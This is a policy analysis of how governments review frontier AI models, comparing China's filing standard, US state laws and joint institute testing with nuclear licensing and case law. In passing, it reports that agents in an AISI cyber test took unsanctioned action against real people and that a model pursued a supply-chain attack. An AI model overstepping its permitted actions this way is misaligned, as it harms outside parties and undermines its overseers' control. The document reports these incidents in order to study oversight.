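The last rule prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. None of the other reviewers compared here limits excessive caution.

With 1,000 questions, the 90% mark reliably separates models just below it from models just above it. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would pass only about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 92% would pass about 99% of the time. However, the result also depends on the questions. Under the standard, companies are expected to build their own question banks, so a company with easier questions could pass with a worse model.

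The standard's questions cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, unreliable answers in sensitive services, and content that officials consider politically or socially harmful. They hardly cover the dangers that AISI tests for. A model could give acceptable answers to 95% of the questions, pass easily, and still be able to break into a company's network. A model that is harmless by British or European criteria could also fail because it discusses forbidden political subjects.

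China's filing system shows that a government can set numerical limits and apply them before release. It offers little evidence about whether a government could do the same for catastrophic risk, because officials can read a thousand answers and count the bad ones but have no comparable sample of catastrophes.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 holds developers to their own published frameworks and covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in its internal use of models, which outsiders seldom learn about.

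In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies know most about their models, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Ziosi et al. argue that this reduces the risk of locking in bad rules too early without leaving the public unprotected in the meantime.

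This argument is reasonable, but it means the law doesn't set a common limit. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe (for example, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people) but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for one. Two developers whose limits differ a hundredfold can therefore both comply. Reports written to the same outline could help California discover such a difference, but the law doesn't require the developers to remove it.

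New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow the same approach. *Trust but Verify* says that California's law inspired both. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator. These differences affect how quickly officials hear about a problem and who handles it, but developers still decide what level of risk to permit.

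Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were making some practices legal requirements. The practices that have become law so far mostly involve writing, publishing and reporting. The separate laws have become more alike on incident reporting. California, New York and the EU all require it, and in October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents too.

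### The same model in three laboratories

If governments agreed on a limit, they would also need to measure models the same way. Ten members of an international network of AI institutes, founded in 2024, are working on this: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member of the network.

For the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results on school mathematics problems and a reading comprehension test.

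| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Singapore's first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after the institutes compared their code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams used the same model and the same mathematics problems, but the model made almost three times as many errors in Singapore's first result as in the American one. With a pass mark of 90%, it would have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries. The teams traced the difference in scores to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how much text they let the model write. After they dealt with these causes, the largest gap between teams fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

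The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent more time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. None of the teams made a mistake, but their choices about how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance could decide the outcome of a safety review. If a score of 80 had been the threshold for stronger safeguards, only the American team's result would have triggered them.

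Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on testing in different languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. For most languages, the models were more lenient than the human reviewers. A country that relied on automated judges could therefore approve agents that a country with human reviewers would reject, even under the same written rules.

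In the same exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested how well two models could hack. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as evidence of the office's technical skill, which matters now that the office can demand access to models. The testers found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. They warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and less than a year later AISI found that recent models kept improving up to 100 million tokens. A method that governments agree on one year may be too weak for the next year's models, so they will have to renew the agreement regularly.

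Members of an international network have made progress on common testing methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (AI Security Institute, February 2026) says they agreed that testers should define their purpose, explain their methods, report uncertainty and check the records of each test for errors. They had not settled which details testers should share, how flexible report templates should be, or whether an evaluation must explain how the measured ability could lead to harm. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, July 2026) announced the network's first guidance document, which includes advice on making results comparable. The document advises testers on measurement and doesn't cover what a government should do about a dangerous result.

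Members also have national aims. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026).

### Could one government accept another's review?

No government seems to have agreed to accept another's review of a frontier model in place of its own, but there are some weaker links. The EU's Code tells developers to take account of the international network's officially endorsed guidance when they identify risks. California's law lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reports. The British and American institutes have also tested models together. They examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi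 K3, a Chinese model, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading American models. That assessment appeared on the British institute's site weeks after the US administration had reportedly told CAISI, the American institute, to stop publishing its own.

Accepting another country's review would save time and reduce the risks of testing, because every additional institute that runs a dangerous model has to contain it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later analysis explained why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on.

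But repeated reviews catch errors. Singapore's figure of 89.9% might have stood if the British and American teams hadn't run the same problems. A sensible compromise would be for one institute to run the expensive tests and give the others its code and full records, as the three teams did in 2024. That requires governments to share model access, or at least detailed results, and the US government became less willing to share access in September 2026.

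### The US-first request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave access only to American organisations. Politico later reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the UK's AISI until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

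ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This could fit the official's statement if US testers had finished with Astra first. Even so, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the other of the two strongest American models of early September. A ranking based on the models AISI had could make Astra appear to lead only because Mythos 5.1 was absent. De Zoete said AISI could still test models that represented the industry's main advances. That is enough to follow the general trend, but comparing companies requires each company's best model.

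The US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, a reason that had little to do with the quality of British testing. This is a reasonable use of a short head start, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But the delay leaves AISI less time to test. If a developer planned to release a model 30 days after finishing it and the US review took 21 days, AISI would have nine. If its tests needed two weeks, it would have to skip some or publish after the release.

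The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the Telegraph's report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its access. But according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

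The reversal helps comparison between countries, but AISI's access depends on the goodwill of two American companies and their government. The Commission can demand access by law, at least for models sold in the EU. AISI would need a similar law to be sure of testing every major model, but a developer could respond by keeping its model out of Britain.

### Does the strictest market set the standard?

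Some people expect companies to adopt common standards without any agreement between governments. Under what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", companies follow a large market's strict rules everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making several.

Whether a company applies a European safeguard worldwide depends on the costs. Suppose a company earns $100 million a month, including $20 million in Europe, and a new European safeguard annoys some customers and costs 2% of revenue wherever the company uses it. Using it worldwide would cost $2 million a month. If a separate European version cost $5 million a month to maintain, the company would use the safeguard everywhere. But if the safeguard cost 10% of revenue, using it worldwide would cost $10 million a month. Limiting it to Europe would cost $7 million, made up of $5 million for maintenance and $2 million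 in lost European revenue, so the company would do that instead.

For frontier models, the mechanism probably works best for tests and reports. A model has the same underlying abilities wherever it is used, so a developer that runs a biology test for the AI Office already has the result for other regulators. Deadlines also spread easily. If an accident affects critical infrastructure in several places and each law applies, a developer that learns of it on 1 March may have to tell the AI Office by 3 March, New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. The developer has little reason to prepare three separate reports, so California may receive its report almost two weeks early. OpenAI has already written a single governance framework for its European and Californian duties.

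Safeguards and access are easier to vary by country, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can change what users in each place may do. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, but by September it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

China is the clearest example of a country with its own review standards. A Chinese developer can filter a chatbot's political answers at home without doing so abroad, and foreign governments have no reason to adopt China's list of forbidden subjects. Foreign reviewers can still test many Chinese models without permission because the models are open-weight. AISI found in July 2026 that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier,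 compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But AISI gets the weights at the same time as everyone else, so its review comes too late to affect the release.

Common rules also face a political obstacle. In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Brussels effect can work without Trump's agreement, because American companies can follow European rules for commercial reasons, but it depends on a strict rule that companies can copy. On catastrophic risk, the EU and California require developers to have limits but let them choose the numbers, so a company that follows European procedure everywhere still applies its own limit.

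## Did licensing nuclear plants one at a time tighten the rules?

American nuclear regulators review every commercial reactor and can refuse to license it, a power no single regulator has over every company's frontier AI models. In the 1960s and 1970s, they reviewed plants one at a time, and their requirements became much stricter, even for plants already under construction. Accidents and new knowledge seem to have caused most of the tightening, and the individual reviews then spread it from plant to plant.

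The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. Utilities applied for the operating licence two or three years before they finished building.

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. According to a short history by the NRC, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. That left each employee with nearly five times as many cases, and the average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months.

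The plants were also getting bigger. Manufacturers were designing reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had operated one larger than about 200, so reviewers had no proven plant of similar size for comparison. Manufacturers didn't enlarge the containment buildings in proportion, and experts began to worry that a melted core could break through one.

### How a requirement moved from plant to plant

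The industry called the stream of new requirements "ratcheting". Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff discussed the complaint in a December 1973 report, which accompanies the AEC's *Regulatory Requirements Review Committee* (1974). They distinguished a "forefit", a new requirement for later applicants, from a "backfit", a new requirement for a plant that had already passed its review.

The staff gave several reasons for ratcheting. The industry was only about 15 years old, and its technology was still changing. Reviewers wanted large safety margins where they had little test data. To speed up permits, the AEC had also approved many plants from rough designs, then found unacceptable details when the plants were nearly complete. None of these reasons involves holding each plant to the standard of the safest one so far, as in the earlier worked example.

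Earlier plants influenced what reviewers accepted. After dealing with a safety problem at one plant, the staff could write up the solution as a "Branch Technical Position" so that other reviewers would treat the problem the same way. A utility could propose a different solution, but Schroeder, a senior AEC licensing official, warned in the speech *Implementation of Standard Review Plans* (1974) that this might mean a longer review and more questions. An optional solution could therefore become almost compulsory for later plants.

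New requirements also reached plants already under construction. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) that reviewers judged applications for operating licences against the latest staff guidance. Utilities had built their plants to the guidance in force when they got their construction permits. They could contest the new requirements, but they usually gave in because an idle plant cost more than the changes.

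Delays could expose a plant to more new requirements, which could delay it further. Suppose a plant would take six years to build under fixed rules, the staff add five requirements a year, and each one delays completion by a month. Construction then takes more than ten years, and the plant has to meet about 51 new requirements instead of the 30 added in the first six years.

### The Standard Review Plan

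By late 1974 the AEC had about 220 people reviewing safety, up from about 70 two years earlier, so at least two-thirds of them were new to the work. The agency asked senior reviewers to write down how they did their jobs. They produced about 220 plans, one for each main part of a utility's safety report. Each plan set out what to examine, which criteria to apply, which steps to follow and what kind of conclusion to reach.

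The NRC published the collection in November 1975. Its main purpose, according to the abstract of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, was "to assure the quality and uniformity of staff reviews". It also gave managers a baseline for judging proposed changes. In 1974, the AEC had set up a committee of senior officials to decide whether, when and to which plants each significant change should apply. The formal process also allowed the committee to approve relaxations.

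Schroeder told the industry that the plans were a "snapshot" of existing practice, not an attempt to add requirements. He admitted that writing the practice down would reveal details that many in the audience hadn't noticed. Writing a practice down can also tighten it. If half the reviewers had been checking eight points and the other half ten, a plan listing all ten would make reviews stricter for half the applicants.

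The plan gave every reviewer the same text, but there is little evidence that it made their decisions uniform. The staff kept revising it and applied the latest version to plants designed under earlier ones. They also had other ways of making demands, as many as 87 according to the NRC's most senior staff official. The staff once urged a utility to install a $2 million computer system for monitoring radiation exposure, which proved unreliable, but then didn't require other utilities to do the same. The GAO report also quotes the NRC telling Congress in 1983 that, historically, "no central point" had controlled the nature and pace of new requirements, so the 1974 committee evidently hadn't brought them under control.

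### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In 1975, a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled critical safety systems before the operators shut the plant down safely. Regulators knew fire was a risk and had issued general criteria, but they had never told utilities in detail how to meet them. Years of individual reviews had left the same gap at plant after plant, because comparing a new plant with an approved one doesn't reveal a weakness they share.

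The NRC wrote detailed fire standards in 1976 and persuaded many utilities to adopt them. About 20 plants still had unresolved issues, so in 1980 the agency issued a binding rule for every plant licensed before January 1979. It reviewed newer plants under the Standard Review Plan, whose guidance left the exact measures open to negotiation. The fire led to stricter standards for every plant, but not to a single set of requirements.

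In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut off the emergency cooling water, which exposed the nuclear fuel and damaged the core. Investigators blamed poor training and weak emergency planning, among other things. The NRC then required all plants to have an emergency centre away from the reactor and equipment that could analyse the cooling water within an hour of an accident.

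These were real lessons, but the NRC acted on some of them too quickly. In January 1980 it told utilities to put the emergency centre within a mile of the plant, and in November it said the centre should be more than five miles away. Two utilities had already built theirs and expected to spend $2–3 million per plant on modifications. The agency also required utilities to install instruments to measure the water level in the reactor before it knew whether they were feasible. By the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 affected reactors had the instruments, but none were in use, though the NRC's senior staff official had concluded in 1982 that they would substantially improve safety.

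A stricter requirement could even make a plant less safe. From 1977, the NRC expected emergency diesel generators to reach full power within ten seconds in regular tests. If a generator failed more than once in 100 tests, the utility had to test it more often. A generator with a true failure rate of 1% had about a 26% chance of exceeding that limit. The extra tests wore out the generator, and in 1983 an NRC technical committee concluded that the test requirements were reducing safety.

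Still, thorough review probably improved safety overall. Reactors whose operating licence reviews took 10% longer later reported about 4% fewer safety events per month.

### Making the regulator justify new demands

A 1970 rule let regulators order backfits that offered "substantial, additional protection". They formally invoked it only once, in 1973, and the owner shut the plant down to avoid the expense. Otherwise they relied on informal pressure.

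*Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Mikva, 1987) describes complaints about the rule from both sides. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the rule hadn't made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the NRC's own reform task force said that backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have reduced safety. Both could be right, because the NRC could put pressure on a plant waiting for its licence much more easily than on one already running.

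The NRC's 1985 rule required officials to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase justified the cost. It also counted a new staff interpretation of an old regulation as a backfit, so officials could no longer use the main informal way of tightening the rules without that analysis. They could skip the analysis if a plant was breaking existing requirements or needed urgent action to prevent undue risk.

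The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, challenged the 1985 rule in court. Judge Mikva held that under the law, the NRC must define and enforce "adequate protection" without considering cost, but may weigh costs when it requires more than that. The court struck down the rule because the NRC's explanation blurred this distinction by implying that cost could influence new interpretations of adequate protection. The NRC issued a clearer version in 1988, and the court upheld it in July 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

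The cost test slows the tightening of requirements but can make plants less alike. Suppose a $10 million change would halve a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cause $10 billion of harm. The expected benefit is about $15 million at a plant with 30 years left to run, so the change passes, but only $5 million at an identical plant with ten years left, so it fails there. The rule is also one-sided, since officials must justify tightening a requirement but not loosening one.

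### Certifying a design once

The AEC had wanted standard designs since 1972, partly because fixing a design for a set period would limit ratcheting. In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, a procedure for certifying a reactor design for use at many plants. A utility that chooses a certified design can apply for a single licence to build and operate it, and the NRC concentrates on the site and the utility. The single licence removes the gap between permit and licence, when many requirements used to change. Like medical device clearance, this procedure relies on an earlier approval, but the NRC has fully reviewed the design that the utility cites.

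Only two U.S. reactors have gone into service under this procedure, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. They share a site and a design, so they can't show whether certification makes plants across the country more alike.

A detailed certificate can itself cause delays, because the builder needs approval to depart from it. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting utilities make some of these changes more easily. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's view that some of Vogtle's requests for changes "may not have been important to safety". The NRC also proposed giving up its power to order changes to a certified design for the sake of "increased standardization". Utilities would face fewer surprises, but their plants could become less alike.

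### What the changes cost and what caused them

The GAO report gives utilities' cost figures for 35 of the older operating plants. By the end of 1982, backfits had cost an average of $57.7 million per plant, including $14.9 million related to Three Mile Island. For seven of the plants, the auditors also broke down the costs by reason.

| Reason for the change | Cost at seven plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
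| Possible breaches of existing requirements | $121.5 million | 35.4% |
| Faults in approved designs | $80.1 million | 23.3% |
| A higher level of safety than before | $132.0 million | 38.5% |
| Other | $9.6 million | 2.8% |

Changes in the first category mostly enforced existing rules, and those in the second corrected faults found through experience or new analysis. If comparison between plants created new requirements, they should mostly appear in the third. But the utilities attributed $98.1 million of the total at these seven plants to Three Mile Island. If all of that belongs in the third category, only $33.9 million remains there, about 10% of the total, and some of it paid for protection against sabotage. The remainder would be larger if some of the Three Mile Island changes corrected design faults and so belong in the second category.

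Comparison between plants probably did more to spread requirements. In 1979 the NRC ordered inspections at every plant because it was concerned that utilities had attached pipe supports wrongly. One utility found and fixed serious problems, while another spent more than $3 million and found none.

These figures come from the utilities, which had an interest in blaming the regulator, and nobody made a matching estimate of the benefits. The figures also leave out plants still under construction, where ratcheting was probably strongest. Construction costs rose for other reasons too, including inflation, high interest rates and the difficulty of building much larger plants.

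The effects of construction delays and interest rates are hard to separate because they multiply each other. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays interest until the plant opens. Stretching construction from six years to ten adds about $95 million in interest at a 4% rate and $308 million at 10%. An analyst could blame the extra $213 million on the regulator who caused the delay or on the rise in interest rates.

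### Did the plants become more alike?

American plants came to share more requirements, especially after the two accidents, and the NRC's reviews could bring them up to a common minimum. Their designs still differed because utilities chose their own manufacturers and engineering firms, and the rules for a plant depended partly on when it got its licence.

France's state-owned utility, EDF, standardised its nuclear plants by ordering reactors in series from one manufacturer. It connected 58 to the grid between 1977 and 1999, in three main sizes: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. The regulator could assess much of a design once for the whole series, and EDF could apply a lesson from one reactor to the others in its series. Construction costs rose much less than in the United States, although the later series still cost more per megawatt. Standardisation doesn't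 fully explain the smaller rise, because France also had a single buyer, steady orders and state backing.

Reactors built to a standard design also share its faults. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in the safety pipes of a reactor at Civaux, one of France's four largest. It found similar cracks at other reactors and had to shut several down for inspection and repair. The shutdowns helped push French nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest level in more than 30 years.

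## Do decisions that follow precedent settle into one rule?

Unlike the nuclear regulators, who could issue one binding rule for many plants after the Browns Ferry fire, appeal judges in countries such as the United States and England make much of the law one dispute at a time. Each decision becomes a precedent that later judges follow or must explain departing from. Reviewers of frontier AI models also work case by case, so the courts' long record is useful evidence of whether separate decisions add up to one standard.

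### Why case law might improve by itself

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, describe several theories of why judge-made law should improve over time. The judge Benjamin Cardozo argued in 1921 that it improves as judges with different outlooks decide one case after another. In 1977 the economists Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed that it can improve regardless of the judges' wisdom, because bad rules lead to costly outcomes and so people challenge them in court more often than good ones.

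Suppose people challenge 20% of bad rules and 5% of good ones each year, and judges settle every challenge by tossing a coin. Then each year 10% of the bad rules become good, and 2.5% of the good ones become bad. In the long run about 80% of the rules are good, even though the judges choose at random.

The result depends on who brings the challenges. If only companies go to court, and only against rules they find too strict, then only strict rules ever change, and eventually every rule is loose. AI reviews have this weakness because a developer can press officials or its own reviewers to relax a standard, but members of the public can't appeal a decision to release a model.

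### Judges who distinguish earlier cases

A judge who dislikes a precedent can often accept it but limit its scope so that it doesn't apply, usually by pointing to a fact that the earlier case didn't involve. Lawyers call this "distinguishing" a case. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) describe it as the more typical of the two main ways courts revise precedent. The other is overruling, in which a court replaces the old rule with a new one.

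*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) mathematically models judges who have policy preferences and can distinguish precedents with some effort. As an invented example, suppose courts must decide when a dog's owner should pay for a bite. Two facts matter: how aggressive the breed is and how crowded the place was. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally common. Ideally, the owner should pay whenever the two scores add up to more than 1.

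The first judge considers only the breed and makes owners pay if its aggressiveness scores above 0.5. This gives the wrong result in 25% of cases. For example, the owner of a fairly aggressive dog (0.6) has to pay even in an almost empty field (0.1).

A later judge notices that crowding matters and distinguishes the first case. Owners of less aggressive dogs must now pay if crowding was above 0.75, and owners of more aggressive dogs do not pay if it was below 0.25. This halves the share of wrong results. If the second judge sympathises with victims and lowers both thresholds by 0.125, the share is 15.6%, which is worse than under an impartial judge but still much better than before. A strongly biased judge who lowers both thresholds by 0.25 cancels the whole gain.

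| Rule | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Breed only, line at 0.5 | 25% |
| Crowding added by an impartial judge | 12.5% |
| Crowding added by a judge who somewhat favours victims | 15.6% |
| Crowding added by a judge who strongly favours victims | 25% |
| Breed only, line at 0.8 | 34% |
| Crowding then added by an impartial judge | 17% |

The last two rows show how an early bias persists. If the first judge favoured owners and drew the line at 0.8, an impartial successor could undo much of the bias but would still have to work around that line.

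Distinguishing a case takes effort, so a judge who finds the existing rule tolerable may leave it alone, while one who disagrees with it has more reason to do the work. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore find that judges with diverse views distort the law through their biases but also bring new facts into it through their disagreements. The law improves on average, though it may never reach the best rule.

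Overruling lacks this benefit. Suppose half the judges want the line for breed at 0.3 and half want it at 0.7, and each replaces the other side's rule whenever a case allows. The line keeps moving, 29% of the results are wrong, and no judge considers crowding. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that overruling produces unstable rules that rarely converge on an efficient one.

AI developers have done things that resemble both distinguishing a precedent and overruling one. When Anthropic offered the same model to the public with extra blocks and to a few partners without them, it considered who had access as well as what the model could do. Replacing its threshold for automated research was closer to overruling.

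### A test on 461 court decisions

Niblett and colleagues tested whether real case law converges. They studied the economic loss rule, which stops people from suing in tort (the law of wrongs such as negligence) over a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue for furniture the rain ruins. The reasoning is that a builder and a customer can agree in their contract who pays for poor work.

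The researchers collected the 461 American state appeal decisions they could find that applied the rule to a construction dispute between 1970 and 2005. They chose construction because it changed little over those years and works in much the same way in every state, so courts had no obvious need for different rules.

The researchers recorded whether the court in each decision applied the rule or made an exception. Courts in most states accept some exceptions, such as fraud. The researchers called an exception "idiosyncratic" if only a few courts accepted it and others had rejected it in similar cases. All exceptions should become rarer if courts were converging on the strict rule, but only the idiosyncratic ones should if courts were converging on the rule with its usual exceptions.

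| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Court applied the rule | 290 | 62.9% |
| Widely accepted exception | 114 | 24.7% |
| Idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12.4% |

For about twenty years the courts seemed to converge. Exceptions of both kinds became rarer, and by the mid-1990s courts made idiosyncratic ones in only about 10% of cases. Then both the total and the idiosyncratic share rose again. Most of the idiosyncratic exceptions were ones that other courts had already considered and rejected. The researchers say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written the paper ten years earlier. Developers have been publishing safety policies only since 2023, so a few years in which those policies became more alike would be weak evidence that they will stay alike.

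States also diverged. Colorado's courts held that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they don't. Among the five states with the most cases, California's courts made exceptions in 53% of decisions and New York's in 16%. Exceptions became rarer over time in California and more common in Florida. Region, economic growth, how states choose their judges and the judges' political leanings explained none of this variation.

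Experience made courts somewhat more consistent. Courts in states with more cases made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to contain one than its later decisions. But 76% of the idiosyncratic exceptions since 1997 came from states with ten or more cases, so experience didn't stop courts from departing from the usual rule.

Plaintiffs adapted too, and as courts rejected negligence claims, more of them claimed fraud or misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to block. That explains part of the rise in widely accepted exceptions, but not the rise in idiosyncratic ones. Sympathy for weak plaintiffs may have contributed to the latter, but the evidence is mixed. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, faced a strong defendant, compared with 7.4% where both sides were strong. The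 share was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff faced a weak defendant.

In 1986 the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the rule in a shipping case. The decision didn't bind state courts, so it tested whether prominent but non-binding guidance helps courts converge. After that, state courts denied the plaintiff recovery in 76% of decisions that cited the case and 63% of those that didn't. But judges may have cited it to support conclusions they had already reached. The researchers found no effect on the speed of convergence, and courts cited the case less and less from the early 1990s.

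The study covers one disputed doctrine, on the border between contract and tort, and judges would probably agree sooner on a less controversial one. The study's few coded variables can also miss facts that justified different results. The researchers concede that their data can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains the pattern. Judges dissented in 19% of the cases with idiosyncratic exceptions and in only 9% of those with widely accepted ones, which suggests that colleagues who knew the facts were more likely to disagree with the idiosyncratic exceptions.

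The law may still have been fairly settled within individual states. If so, a person could predict how a New York court would decide a case but would learn little from that about how a California court would decide it.

### Judging one case at a time

Reviewers can be inconsistent even when they agree about which cases are worse. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues asked 1,035 jury-eligible Texans to judge short accounts of harm. In the legal cases, a company with yearly profits of about $150 million had already lost and owed $500,000 in compensation. Some participants set punitive damages, an extra payment meant as punishment, and others rated how severe the punishment should be.

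Each person first judged one case alone, then compared it with a second case from a different category and judged that too. One pair included a childproof cap that failed, leaving a child in hospital, and a firm that sold repainted cars as new. The median award in injury cases averaged $1 million when people judged them alone and $2.25 million when they judged them after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly. Severity ratings followed the same pattern.

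The researchers' explanation is that people who see one case compare it with others of the same kind. An eagle seems large and a cabin seems small because we compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Jurors likewise compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries, so an outrageous fraud can draw a heavier penalty than an ordinary injury, even if jurors who saw both cases would consider the injury more serious.

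AI reviewers can make the same error because they assess each type of danger separately. Suppose a model adds a 3 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people, and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100. The expected deaths are 30 a year from the pandemic and one a year from the cyberattack. A biology team might rate the pandemic risk low while a cybersecurity team rated the cyberattack risk high, and the developer would then strengthen the wrong safeguards.

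Sunstein and colleagues identify a second source of inconsistency, which they call the translation problem. People broadly agree on how to rank cases of the same kind, but they have no shared way to turn a ranking into dollars. If two juries both rate a company's conduct 6 out of 10, but one awards $100,000 per point and the other $1 million, their awards will be $600,000 and $6 million. In the researchers' earlier experiments, mock juries that had discussed the same case sometimes chose amounts that differed by a factor of 100 or more. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical real cases against BMW in Alabama, before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

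Developers also have to translate how dangerous a model is into how strong its safeguards should be. Two developers could agree that one model is more dangerous than another, but one could require its classifiers to block 95% of attacks and the other 99.9%.

The experiment was limited because people judged brief summaries on their own, without a trial or discussion, and the researchers deliberately paired categories that differ in seriousness. The researchers advise against simply showing jurors other cases, because whoever chose the cases could push awards up or down, much as a developer's choice of baseline can decide whether a model's marginal risk looks acceptable. They think that judges who compare cases across categories, or an agency that sets a schedule of penalties, would do better. When they examined the penalties that federal agencies already imposed, however, they found that each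 agency's penalties made sense on their own but were inconsistent with those of other agencies.

### General rules or individual decisions

Government agencies, unlike courts, can usually choose between deciding cases and writing general rules. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that choice in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. No rule prohibited this, and the SEC accepted that they had acted in good faith. It still required them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus interest.

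In 1943 the Court rejected the SEC's order because the agency had relied on earlier court decisions that didn't support it. The SEC then reached the same result for a different reason, the conflict of interest that such purchases create, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The Court also held that the choice between making a rule and issuing an individual order lies mainly with the agency.

The Court said agencies should use rules as much as possible, but gave three reasons why they sometimes can't:

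- a problem may arise that the agency couldn't reasonably have foreseen;
- the agency may not have enough experience to turn a tentative judgement into a firm rule;
- the problem may vary too much for a general rule to cover it.

All three apply to frontier AI, where reviewers keep finding abilities that no earlier model had. But the Court attached the condition that judges assess an agency's order only on the reasons the agency gave, which must be clear enough to understand.

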